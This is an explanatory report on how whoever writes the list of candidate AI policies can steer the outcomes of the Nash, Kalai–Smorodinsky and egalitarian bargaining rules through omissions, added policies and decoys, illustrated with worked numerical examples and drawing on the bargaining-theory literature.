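# Agenda control in bargaining over AI behavior: how the list of candidate policies steers the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes

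## What is a candidate list, and how do the three bargaining rules choose from it?

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a group may choose among. In a legislature, it belongs to whoever drafts the motions. It also exists in bargaining, where parties with conflicting interests look for an agreement they will all accept. Since 1950, economists have devised formal rules that take a set of possible agreements and return one of them. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that such a rule can be used to predict which agreement bargainers will reach or to recommend one, as an arbitrator would. For either use, someone must first supply the set of possible agreements.

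Researchers have proposed using these bargaining rules to decide how an AI system should behave when the people who share it disagree. Suppose two groups must share one assistant but want it to handle politically contested questions differently. The developer writes down a few policies, finds out how much each group values each one, and applies a bargaining rule to choose among them. A policy is a complete way for the system to behave, which the groups accept or reject as a whole. These policies form the candidate list, and whoever decides what goes on it is the list-maker, here the developer. Even if the rule treats both groups with perfect fairness, the list-maker may still have a good deal of influence, because a policy missing from the list cannot be chosen.

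Almost none of the underlying theory concerns AI. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) discusses trade between nations, wage talks between an employer and a union, and two people bartering their belongings. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) is closer to the AI case. Its bargainers are conflicting moral theories, and its options are the acts open to one undecided person. Applying the theory to AI policies requires some assumptions. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, so a developer would need reliable measurements of what the groups want. Each group must also count as a single bargainer, although its members may well disagree.

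### The numbers the rules work on

A utility is a number that expresses how much a group values an option. Following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Nash used utilities whose zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If u describes a group's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. A policy with a utility of 6 is therefore not twice as good for the group as one with a utility of 3. Differences between utilities can still be meaningfully compared, because they reflect which gambles the group would accept.

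Each policy gives one utility to Group 1 and one to Group 2, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. The feasible set contains all the points that the candidate list makes attainable. The disagreement point gives the utilities the groups receive if they agree on nothing, and all three rules use each group's gain over its utility at this point. Kıbrıs points out that a policy needs the consent of both groups, while either group can cause disagreement alone by refusing. An acceptable option must therefore leave each group at least as well off as disagreement would.

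The running example has the disagreement point at (0,0) and two policies on the list:

- A = (7,4), which gives Group 1 a utility of 7 and Group 2 a utility of 4
- B = (5,6), which gives Group 1 a utility of 5 and Group 2 a utility of 6

The ideal point consists of each group's highest utility from any acceptable option in the feasible set, found separately for each group. Group 1 does best under A and Group 2 under B, so the ideal point is (7,6). No listed policy reaches it, so the groups have something to bargain about. One policy Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

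The disagreement point is harder to identify for an AI system than for Bill and Jack, who keep their own goods if they don't agree. Perhaps neither group gets the assistant, or perhaps the developer's default behavior stays in place. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories, which cannot literally leave a negotiation, and they consider several substitutes. One is the worst utility each party could get from the available options. Another is the average result of letting a randomly chosen party decide. A third is an outcome outside the set of options, such as the result of doing nothing.

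The choice of disagreement point matters a great deal for agenda control. Under the first substitute, A and B would yield a disagreement point of (5,4). A would then give Group 2 no gain and B would give Group 1 none, so A and B would tie under all three rules below. Worse, the disagreement point would shift whenever someone edited the list. Fixing it at (0,0) removes this channel of influence, so the list affects the outcome only through the options it contains.

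### The three rules on a finite list

A policy x gives the two groups utilities x₁ and x₂. The disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), and the ideal point is (m₁, m₂). Each rule chooses only from acceptable policies.

**Nash solution:** choose the policy that maximizes (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

**Kalai–Smorodinsky solution:** choose the policy that maximizes the smaller of (x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) and (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

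**Egalitarian solution:** choose the policy that maximizes the smaller of (x₁ − d₁) and (x₂ − d₂).

The Nash solution multiplies the gains, so a policy that gives one group almost nothing scores badly unless the other group gains enormously. The restriction to acceptable policies matters because two losses also multiply to a positive number. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived the second rule for two bargainers in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, using different axioms from Nash's. This rule divides each group's gain by the largest gain that group could get, then makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible. The egalitarian rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, skips the division and compares the gains directly.

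With the disagreement point at (0,0), gains equal utilities and the arithmetic is short.

| Policy | Product of gains | Shares of largest possible gain | Kalai–Smorodinsky score | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (7,4) | 28 | 7/7 and 4/6 | 0.667 | 4 |
| B = (5,6) | 30 | 5/7 and 6/6 | 0.714 | 5 |

All three rules pick B here, but they can disagree. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1, and both get zero utility if they fail to agree. When the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate country's is the square root of t, the Nash rule sets the tariff at one third, while the other two set it at about 0.38.

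Textbooks often describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the point of equal shares and the egalitarian solution as the point of equal gains. A short list may contain no such point. Neither A nor B gives the groups equal gains or equal shares. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, warn that the equality definitions fail when the number of options is finite. Defining the rules as making the smaller share or the smaller gain as large as possible avoids the problem. Nagahisa and Tanaka (2002) define the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule this way in *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化*, a Japanese paper on finite lists. The Nash formula applies to finite lists unchanged, and Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, derived it from axioms for that case.

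Ties are still possible. If the list also held a policy (5,7), it would dominate B, because it is better for Group 2 and no worse for Group 1. The egalitarian rule would score both policies at 5, since it depends only on the smaller gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would score both at 5/7. The Nash rule would score the new policy higher, 35 to 30. Nagahisa and Tanaka accept such ties and let their rule return every policy with the top score. They contrast it with economist Haruo Imai's older rule, which ranks policies by how the worst-off party fares and breaks ties by how the next worst-off fares. Imai's rule never selects a dominated option, but a tiny change in the utilities can shift its choice sharply.

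The egalitarian rule, unlike the other two, also needs a common scale on which a gain of 4 for one group counts the same as a gain of 4 for the other. Suppose the developer halves all of Group 1's numbers, which doesn't change that group's preferences. A becomes (3.5,4) and B becomes (2.5,6). The Nash products fall to 14 and 15, so B still wins, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares do not change. But the smallest gains are now 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so the egalitarian rule switches to A. Whoever sets the scale can therefore influence the egalitarian outcome, even if someone else writes the list.

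Parties can also have different weights. Kıbrıs describes a weighted Nash rule that raises each party's gain to a power reflecting its bargaining strength, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight each moral theory by the probability that the undecided person assigns to it. A developer might want to weight groups by size. In the running example, the two groups have equal weight.

### Choosing one policy or drawing lots

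So far the rules could choose only A or B. Nash also let bargainers agree on a lottery, a random mixture of listed policies, which each group values at its expected utility. In his example, Mr. Smith knows a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac, and he values that prospect at the average of the two cars' utilities. On the graph, the lotteries over A and B fill the straight line between the two points. With three or more policies, they fill the area between the points. The resulting set is convex, as most of classical bargaining theory assumes.

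If A is drawn with probability p, Group 1's expected gain is 5 + 2p and Group 2's is 6 − 2p. The Nash rule maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest at p = 1/4, where each group expects 5.5 and the product is 30.25, slightly above B's 30. The egalitarian rule chooses the same lottery because the gains are equal there. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each group the same share of its largest possible gain, so (5 + 2p)/7 = (6 − 2p)/6 and p = 6/13. Group 1 then expects about 5.92 and Group 2 about 5.08, each roughly 85 percent of its largest possible gain. All three rules chose B when they had to pick a single policy, but when lotteries are allowed, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses a different one from the other two.

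A lottery between AI policies would naturally mean a single draw before deployment, after which both groups live with the policy drawn. The group that lost might refuse to honor the draw. A system that instead followed A in some conversations and B in others would be following a third policy, which the groups might not value at the average of A and B. Xu and Yoshihara note that researchers have increasingly questioned both assumptions behind convexity, that people maximize expected utility and that they can use lotteries at all. Nagahisa and Tanaka regard a finite set of options as the more realistic starting point.

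Lotteries reduce the list-maker's power but don't remove it, because they can only reach points between the listed policies. Every mixture of A and B gives the two groups a combined utility of 11, so a compromise worth 6 to each is available only if someone adds it to the list.

### Two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

How much a list-maker can do depends heavily on whether a rule responds to options it does not choose. Nash ruled such responses out by assumption. Let c(S) be the option a rule chooses from the set S. His condition is:

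If T contains S, and c(T) is in S, then c(S) = c(T).

If a rule chooses an option from a set, the condition requires it to choose that option again when some of the others are removed. In Xu and Yoshihara's version, which covers rules that allow ties, if at least one of the original winners remains, the winners from the smaller set must be exactly the original winners that remain. Later writers named the condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Kıbrıs prefers "contraction independence", partly because economists dispute whether the removed options are irrelevant.

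In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, Peters and Wakker (1991) prove that a rule for choosing a single option from a convex set satisfies IIA exactly when one fixed set of pairwise comparisons can describe it, with the chosen option beating every other option available. The Nash solution fits this description. For example, B's product of 30 beats A's 28 no matter what else is on the list. The egalitarian solution also compares policies by a number that doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

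Unlike the other two scores, a policy's Kalai–Smorodinsky score depends on what else is on the list. A's score of 0.667 is Group 2's utility from A, which is 4, divided by its utility from B, which is 6. Removing B from the list raises A's score to 1, even though the groups' utilities from A stay the same.

In his 1951 theorem on turning individual rankings into a collective one, the economist Kenneth Arrow used a condition that now goes by the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it for a fixed set of options and changing preferences. For any two options x and y, if every person orders them the same way in two possible sets of individual rankings, then the collective ordering of x and y must also be the same in both, even if people rank the other options differently.

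Arrow helped to blur the distinction. He motivated his condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, which shrinks the set of candidates but presumably leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. Salles (2022), in *The possibility of generalized social choice functions*, finds the same confusion in a 1948 example of Arrow's about the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. Two voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y is deleted and the remaining three options are scored from 3 down to 1, x and z tie at 7. The Borda count therefore fails Nash's test, because x is still available but no longer wins alone.

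Salles gives an example that violates Arrow's own condition. Three voters rank four options, a, b, c and d, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points going to first through last place. The first voter ranks them a, b, c, d, the second c, b, a, d, and the third d, c, b, a. Option b beats a by 5 points to 4. The first voter then changes to a, c, d, b, and a now beats b by 4 points to 3, even though no voter has changed their preference between a and b. Salles also shows that neither Arrow's condition nor Nash's implies the other. Nash's condition is the relevant one for agenda control, because a list-maker changes the options but not the groups' values. "IIA" on its own therefore means Nash's version.

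### What a list-maker can do

A list-maker who wants a different result has three moves open.

Omission means leaving out a policy that the bargaining rule would have chosen. In the running example, a developer who prefers A can leave B off the list, and then all three rules return A because it is the only policy left. Groups that never learn of B can't notice that it is missing.

The list-maker can instead add a new winner, a policy that beats everything already listed. This can appear to help everyone and still leave someone worse off. Nagahisa and Tanaka give a case with the disagreement point at (0,0) and the options (3,0), (0,3) and (1,2), from which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses (1,2). If (1.5,1.5) is added, the rule chooses that option, so the first party gains half a unit and the second loses half a unit.

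The third move is to add a decoy, a policy that is not chosen but changes which other policy is. This cannot work under a rule that satisfies IIA. Suppose the list-maker adds one policy and the rule then chooses some other policy. The chosen policy was already on the shorter list, so by IIA the rule would have chosen it from that list too, and the addition changed nothing. Under any of the three rules, the list-maker can still change the outcome by omitting a policy or by adding one that wins.

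Suppose the developer considers a third policy, C = (12,1). Group 1 values C far more than A or B, while Group 2 finds it barely better than no agreement. None of the three policies dominates another. Because C leaves both groups above the disagreement point, it counts as acceptable, and the developer can defend listing it. Whether adding C changes the outcome depends on the rule.

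## What can a list-maker do to the Nash outcome?

If the groups must settle on a single policy, adding C to the list doesn't change the Nash outcome. C gives gains of 12 and 1, so its product is 12, compared with 28 for A and 30 for B, and B still wins. A developer who prefers A can get it by deleting B. Adding policies can also work if the groups may draw lots, and adding a policy that nobody wants can work if the disagreement point depends on the list.

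The results on the Nash rule come from economics and moral philosophy, apart from one proposal for training language models. The calculations on A, B and C are illustrations made for this report, using invented numbers.

### Nash's axioms

Nash did not begin with the product. He began with conditions that a bargain between two rational and equally skilled people ought to meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. For convex feasible sets, the conditions are:

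- Efficiency: the rule never chooses an option if another available option is better for both groups.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same after the groups swap places, the rule gives them equal gains.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a group's utilities does not change the choice.
- IIA: removing options that the rule did not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions about the bargain, because he had already built scale invariance into his notion of utility. He admitted that IIA was the most complicated of the three and argued for it as follows. Suppose two rational people agree that some bargain would be fair if everything in the set T were possible. They should then be willing to promise each other not to pursue anything outside a smaller set S that contains that bargain, since they lose nothing by promising. Once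 they have promised, they face S, so the fair bargain in S must be the same one. The axiom applies equally when a developer drops policies before the groups see the list, even though those groups, unlike Nash's bargainers, did not choose the restriction and may not know what they gave up.

Each condition excludes rules that the others allow, as Xu and Yoshihara show with examples in a 2004 paper on nonconvex sets. Adding the gains instead of multiplying them violates only scale invariance. Squaring one party's gain before multiplying violates only symmetry, and a rule that returns every efficient option violates only IIA. So the Nash rule is not the only one that satisfies IIA, and a developer who maximized the sum of the groups' gains would get the same resistance to decoys.

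Deleting other policies cannot dislodge the winner, because a policy's Nash product does not depend on the rest of the list. The same is true of any rule that gives each policy a fixed score and picks the highest. But the products stay fixed only if the disagreement point does. Xu and Yoshihara hold it fixed throughout their 2020 survey, as is usual in the theory.

### Does the result survive on a short list?

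Nash's proof relies on convex sets, but a list of two or three policies without lotteries is not convex. Suppose the only options give two parties gains of (5,7) and (7,5). The list is symmetric, so Nash's symmetry condition requires equal gains, but neither option provides them.

*Fair Bargains* restates Mariotti's earlier theorem on finite lists, which avoids this problem by letting the rule return several winners. Symmetry then requires only that if one of two mirror-image options wins, the other wins too. If IIA is also adapted to allow several winners, the only rule that meets all four conditions is the one that returns every option with the highest Nash product. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) identifies this version of IIA with Arrow's 1959 choice axiom, which is different from the condition in his 1951 theorem.

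The running example is small enough to show why the conditions lead to the product. The steps follow Xu and Yoshihara's 2004 proof, cut down to two policies:

1. Multiply Group 2's utilities by 1.2, which scale invariance permits. A becomes (7,4.8) and B becomes (5,7.2).
2. Add the mirror images of both, (4.8,7) and (7.2,5), so that the list is symmetric.
3. The mirror image of B is better for both groups than A, and B is better for both than the mirror image of A. Efficiency therefore rules out A and its mirror image.
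4. By symmetry, B and its mirror image both win.
5. Delete the two mirror images. By IIA, B wins alone against A.

The trick works because B's product is larger than A's. If A's product were larger, some other rescaling would put A ahead. Rescaling can't change which product is larger, because multiplying one group's utilities by 1.2 raises every product by 20 percent.

Mariotti replaces IIA, which has many critics, with a fairness condition named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. Under this condition, a rule may not choose an option if another option, with or without the groups' places swapped, is better in both positions. In the rescaled numbers from Step 3, for example, A gives the groups 7 and 4.8, and B gives them 5 and 7.2. Swapping the groups' places in B gives 7.2 and 5, which is better than A in both positions, so the rule may not choose A. Mariotti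 proves that a rule satisfying this condition and scale invariance always picks from the options with the highest Nash product, on finite lists as well as convex sets. Someone who accepts these two conditions therefore gets a rule that ignores decoys, apart from ties, even if they don't find IIA convincing.

### Adding and deleting policies without lotteries

B wins with a product of 30, so the developer can add any number of policies with lower products without changing the result. Twenty slightly reworded variants of A, none with a product above 28, would not change it, and neither would a hundred policies as lopsided as C. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is less robust here because C raises Group 1's largest possible gain, against which the rule measures the group's share.

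A list-maker who can delete any policy can make any acceptable policy win by deleting every policy with a higher product. If the developer removes B from the list of three, A wins with a product of 28 against C's 12. If it removes A as well, C wins. IIA doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the original winner is still on the list.

An obvious response is to require certain policies to appear on the list. Let R be the set of required policies, and let P be the highest Nash product among them. The developer may add any policy but may not remove one in R. The winning policy must then have a product of at least P, because the best policy in R is always on the list. An added policy with a product of exactly P ties with that policy, and one with a higher product beats it.

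If R contains A and B, then P is 30, and neither C nor any other policy with a product below 30 can win. But the requirement doesn't protect either group's individual gain. If the developer added the policy (16,2), its product of 32 would beat B's 30, and Group 2's gain would fall from 6 to 2. To halve Group 2's gain from B, the developer has to find a policy that at least doubles Group 1's, and the same rule holds for any other factor.

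The worst possible result for one group therefore depends on how much a policy could give the other. If M is the largest gain that any policy could give Group 1, a winning policy must give Group 2 at least P/M. When P is 30, Group 2 is guaranteed 2.5 if M is 12, but only 0.5 if M is 60. The guarantee also depends on which policies R contains. If R contains only A, the developer can omit B and let A win.

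### What changes when the groups can draw lots

Lotteries change the answer about C. With only A and B on the list, the Nash rule chooses a lottery that gives each group an expected gain of 5.5, for a product of 30.25. Once C is on the list, the groups can also mix B with C. If q is the probability of C, the expected gains are 5 + 7q for Group 1 and 6 − 5q for Group 2, and their product is

(5 + 7q)(6 − 5q) = 30 + 17q − 35q².

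The product is largest, at roughly 32.06, when q = 17/70, or about 24 percent. Group 1 then expects 6.7 and Group 2 about 4.79. Compared with the lottery over A and B, Group 1 is 1.2 better off and Group 2 is about 0.71 worse off. If there is a single draw before deployment, Group 2 also has nearly one chance in four of living with a policy it values at 1.

The Nash outcome no longer puts any weight on A. A mixture of B and C with q = 2/7 gives Group 1 the same 7 as A and gives Group 2 about 4.57 instead of 4, so A is no longer efficient, even though neither B nor C dominates it alone.

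| Policies on the list | Nash outcome without lotteries | Nash outcome with lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B = (5,6) | (5.5,5.5) |
| A, B, C | B = (5,6) | (6.7,4.79) |
| B, C | B = (5,6) | (6.7,4.79) |
| A, C | A = (7,4) | A = (7,4) |

The rule still satisfies IIA, even though adding a policy with a very poor score changed the result. Every lottery over A and B gives the groups a combined expected utility of 11, while the new outcome gives them about 11.49, so it was not feasible before C was added. Deleting C would remove the winning lottery, and IIA does not apply when the winner is removed. C is also not a decoy in the strict sense, because the winning lottery includes it.

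This is possible because a mixture can have a higher Nash product than any of the policies in it. The mixture of B and C scores 32.06, although B scores 30 and C only 12. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two equally good options should not produce something better than both. They count it against the Nash rule as a way of handling moral uncertainty. It also means that a list-maker can't tell from a policy's own score whether listing it will affect the outcome.

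A different test does. Let n₁ and n₂ be the groups' gains at the current outcome, and let x be a new policy. Adding x moves the outcome if

x₁/n₁ + x₂/n₂ > 2.

Shifting a small probability from the current outcome to x changes Group 1's gain by a fraction proportional to x₁/n₁ − 1 and Group 2's by a fraction proportional to x₂/n₂ − 1. The product rises if these two fractions add up to more than zero, which is the inequality above. Otherwise, no mixture of x and the current outcome has a larger product. Nash uses the same fact in his proof. He rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1,1), then shows that no available point has coordinates that add up to more than 2.

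For the lottery over A and B, n₁ and n₂ are both 5.5, so any added policy with a combined utility above 11, such as C, which has 13, moves the outcome. Even the policy (11.5,0), which leaves Group 2 no better off than disagreement and has a product of zero, would shift the outcome to about (5.75,5.31).

The inequality also guarantees each group a minimum gain. At the final outcome, no listed policy has a total above 2, since otherwise the outcome would move again. An acceptable policy gives neither group a negative gain, so it gives each group at most twice that group's gain at the final outcome. With two groups and lotteries, each group's expected gain is therefore at least half of what it would gain from any acceptable policy on the list. As long as B is on the list, Group 2's expected gain is at least 3.

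Without lotteries, the Nash outcome has no such floor. The policy (40,1) has a product of 40, so it would beat B and leave Group 2 with 1. With lotteries, adding the same policy would produce a mixture worth about 23.5 to Group 1 and 3.36 to Group 2. Lotteries thus make it easier for a list-maker to move the Nash outcome a little and harder to move it to an extreme, at least if the groups would honor the draw.

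### When the disagreement point depends on the list

So far, the disagreement point has stayed at (0,0). An AI developer may be tempted to use each group's worst listed value instead, because it is easy to find.

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose something very close to this in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, for language models trained on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each party, which scores how much that party likes each response, and then maximizes a Nash product across the parties. The product measures each party's reward from a zero point, which they set at the party's lowest reward among the available responses to the prompt, partly because it is easy to compute. They also mention using the party's reward from some reference policy instead.

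Deleting a losing option can erase the Nash winner's lead. In Zhong and colleagues' opening example, half of the users give the first option a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Both halves give a third, compromise option slightly less than 1, say 0.9. Pooling everyone's comparisons makes the options look equally good. The Nash product, which multiplies each half's gain over its lowest reward, favors the compromise, with 0.81 against zero for the other two. If the second option is deleted, the first half's lowest reward rises to 0.9, which is its reward from the compromise. It therefore gains nothing from the compromise, whose product falls to zero. The first option also scores zero, because the other half gains nothing from it. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss this deletion, but the result follows from their formula.

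The list-maker can also do this on purpose, by adding a policy that nobody would choose. With A and B alone, the disagreement point is (5,4) and the two policies tie. Suppose the developer adds the policy (4.9,0). Both A and B dominate it, so it has no chance of winning. But the disagreement point falls to (4.9,0), and the products become

A: (7 − 4.9) × (4 − 0) = 8.4
B: (5 − 4.9) × (6 − 0) = 0.6.

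A wins easily. If the developer adds (0,3.9) instead, the disagreement point becomes (0,3.9), and the products are

A: (7 − 0) × (4 − 3.9) = 0.7
B: (5 − 0) × (6 − 3.9) = 10.5.

This time B wins. Even if drawing lots is allowed, the rule still chooses A outright in the first case and B outright in the second. The added policies change the outcome by changing which group has more to lose from disagreement. In the first case, disagreement would hurt Group 2 badly but would be only slightly worse than B for Group 1, so Group 2 has the weaker bargaining position and gets the policy it likes less.

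These additions are true decoys, and they succeed even though the Nash formula satisfies IIA. IIA compares lists with the same disagreement point, but the full procedure takes the disagreement point from the list before applying the formula, so an added policy can change that point and the procedure as a whole violates IIA.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noticed the same problem in their work on moral uncertainty. They think people can reasonably dispute IIA, but they find a weaker condition compelling: independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives. If removing options leaves the set of undominated options unchanged and the original choice is still available, the rule should choose it again. An option is dominated if another is better for some parties and worse for none.

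Their example is a philanthropist, Abdullah, who has to choose among four grant applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do, and each view gives the applications a value:

| Application | If all sentient creatures count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of an infectious disease | 15 | 9 |
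| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that Abdullah should choose among the other three as he would have if that application had never come in.

Their example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose Abdullah thinks the two views equally likely and uses the worst value under each as the disagreement point. With only the first three applications, that point is (10,0). Disease eradication gets a product of 5 × 9 = 45 and the other two get zero, so disease eradication wins. Adding the rat experiments to the list lowers the disagreement point to (−50,0). Cash transfers now get 60 × 10 = 600 and disease eradication gets 65 × 9 = 585, so cash transfers win. The outcome is now worse under the view that gives moral weight to rats, because of an added application that is terrible under that same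 view.

The problem comes from letting the list set the scale, which other rules also do. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive a rule that scores each person's worst available option 0 and best 1, then adds up each option's scores. On Abdullah's first three applications, disease eradication wins with 1.4 against 1 for each of the others. After the migraine research is added, cash transfers win by about 1.86 to 1.83. The rule does limit such effects, because an added option cannot change how the others compare if each person's value for it lies within the range of that person's values for the options already listed. The rat experiments fall far outside that range under the first view. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a related rule, which takes its reference set of outcomes as given, would let a planner justify nearly any decision by handpicking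 the set.

### How far does the remedy go?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the disagreement point from the undominated options only. The migraine research then does not affect Abdullah's choice, and the policies (4.9,0) and (0,3.9) do not affect the choice between A and B. This is a clear improvement for a developer determined to derive the disagreement point from the list.

The remedy does not stop a list-maker who picks an undominated decoy such as C, which gives Group 1 more than any other policy does. With A, B and C on the list, the worst values among undominated policies put the disagreement point at (5,1). A's product of gains is then 2 × 3 = 6, while B and C score zero because B gives Group 1 no gain and C gives Group 2 none. Adding C therefore breaks the tie between A and B in A's favor. If the disagreement point stayed at (0,0), adding C would not change the outcome.

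The decoy can be less attractive to Group 1 than C is. A policy (7.1,0) gives Group 1 only 0.1 more than A does and gives Group 2 nothing. It is still undominated, and it moves the disagreement point to (5,0), so A wins with a Nash product of 8 against 0. Likewise, (0,6.1) moves the disagreement point to (0,4), and B wins. Under the remedy, a decoy only has to be slightly better for one group than anything else on the list.

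Allowing lotteries reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With only A and B on the list and the disagreement point at (5,4), the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss between them, which gives expected utilities of (6,5). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this more generally for two parties and two options. If the parties have equal weight, the coin is fair however much more one party has at stake. After the developer adds C, the rule selects a fair coin toss between B and C, and the expected utilities become (8.5,3.5). Adding C therefore lowers Group 2's expected utility by 1.5, compared with about 0.71 when the disagreement point is fixed at (0,0).

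Another approach chooses the reference point and the outcome together. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) shows that suitably extended versions of Nash's axioms lead to a rule that maximizes the Nash product over both. This rule suits bargainers who have no natural disagreement point, but it does not obviously help against a list-maker. If the reference point must be one of the listed policies, a list-maker can make A win again by adding (4.9,0) to A and B. Taking A as the outcome and (4.9,0) as the reference point then gives the largest Nash product available, 8.4.

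It is safer to take the disagreement point from outside the list and keep it there. The reference policy that Zhong and colleagues mention would do this if the developer fixed it in advance, for instance as the model's behavior before the new training. In a revised version of their paper, they drop the minimum and add the same constant to every reward, which keeps all the values positive whatever the parties think of the worst response. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. A developer who could declare the disagreement point to be (4.9,0) would get A without adding anything to the list, so whoever fixes the point needs to do it before knowing which policy it favors.

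## How can a policy that nobody chooses move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome?

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, adding C = (12,1) to the list changes the choice from B to A, even though C scores worst of the three. The groups value A and B as they did before, but C raises Group 1's largest possible gain from 7 to 12, and the rule scores each policy using the share of that gain it gives Group 1.

The theory comes from economics and is not specific to AI. To apply it, a developer would have to measure how much each group values even policies that nobody intends to deploy.

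### From B to A

The switch happens in four steps when the groups must settle on a single policy:

1. With only A and B on the list, the ideal point is (7,6) and B wins by 0.714 to 0.667.
2. The developer adds C. Group 1's ideal rises to 12, while Group 2's stays at 6.
3. Group 1's share falls from 100 to 58 percent under A and from 71 to 42 percent under B. Group 2's shares stay the same.
4. Group 1 now has the smaller share under both A and B. Since the rule makes the smaller share as large as possible, it picks A, which Group 1 prefers.

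| Policy | Shares without C | Score | Shares with C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/7 and 4/6 | 0.667 | 7/12 and 4/6 | 0.583 |
| B | 5/7 and 6/6 | 0.714 | 5/12 and 6/6 | 0.417 |
| C | not listed | | 12/12 and 1/6 | 0.167 |

Group 1 gains 2 and Group 2 loses 2. C is therefore a true decoy.

Adding C has the same effect as giving Group 1 more weight. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) studies versions of the rule in which some parties count for more than others. In its formula, a party's weight and its ideal appear only as a product, so raising Group 1's ideal from 7 to 12 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 12/7, or about 1.7. A developer would have to justify such a weight if it announced one, but it can add C and say that it only gave the groups another option.

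### Why Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted this sensitivity

Howard Raiffa described the rule in 1953. Kalai and Smorodinsky gave it its axioms in 1975, replacing IIA with a condition called individual monotonicity. Kıbrıs states it for any number of parties:

If T contains S, and both have the same disagreement point and the same ideal for every party other than i, then party i gets at least as much from T as from S.

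With two groups, this means that new options cannot hurt Group 1 if they leave Group 2's ideal unchanged, and vice versa. C leaves Group 2's ideal at 6, so the axiom protects Group 1, which does not lose. But C raises Group 1's ideal, so the axiom does not protect Group 2.

The Nash rule violates individual monotonicity. Suppose A, B and C are on the list and the groups may draw lots. The Nash outcome is (6.7,4.79) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (7.88,3.94). Now add D = (11,3), which leaves both ideals unchanged. Both outcomes become the same lottery, a mixture of B and D worth 8.5 to Group 1 and 4.25 to Group 2. Both groups gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but Group 2 loses about half a unit under the Nash rule, even though D allows better compromises and doesn't improve Group 1's best possible result.

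Together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, individual monotonicity leaves only one rule for two parties. The proof in Kıbrıs can be followed on the lotteries over A, B and C, if a group can always receive less than a policy would give it:

1. Divide Group 1's utilities by 12 and Group 2's by 6, so that both ideals equal 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome becomes (0.657,0.657).
2. Keep only this point, the disagreement point, (1,0), (0,1) and the lotteries over them. This smaller set is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require the choice of (0.657,0.657).
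3. Put the other options back. Neither ideal changes, so by individual monotonicity neither group may receive less than 0.657.
4. No available option gives one group more than 0.657 without giving the other less, so the choice stays the same.

The economist Alvin Roth noticed that the proof needs only a weaker axiom, which covers additions that leave every party's ideal unchanged. The Nash rule violates this version too, as the example with D shows.

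The argument for the rule is weaker when the groups cannot draw lots. In the earlier example with (3,0), (0,3) and (1,2), adding (1.5,1.5) left both ideals at 3 but lowered the second party's utility by half a unit. Nagahisa and Tanaka use this case to show that the rule violates the original axiom, individual monotonicity, on finite lists. They replace it with an axiom based on the lowest utility each party gets among the options the rule selects. So a developer who must choose one policy from a short list can't defend the rule by citing individual monotonicity, and still has to deal with decoys.

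### How extreme does a decoy have to be?

To make A win in the running example, a decoy only has to be slightly better for Group 1 than A is. Let M be Group 1's ideal after the decoy is added. B then scores 5/M, and A scores the smaller of 7/M and 4/6. Since 7/M is always larger than 5/M, A wins when 4/6 is also larger than 5/M, that is, when M exceeds 7.5.

Adding the policy (7.6,3.9) is enough to move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. It is nearly a clone of A, slightly better for Group 1 and slightly worse for Group 2. With it on the list, A scores 0.667, B about 0.658 and the near-clone 0.65, so A wins. The near-clone's Nash product is 29.64, below B's 30, so it would not affect the Nash outcome if lotteries are not allowed. Adding it would also be hard to recognize as manipulation, because a developer might well write several versions of the same policy and list them all.

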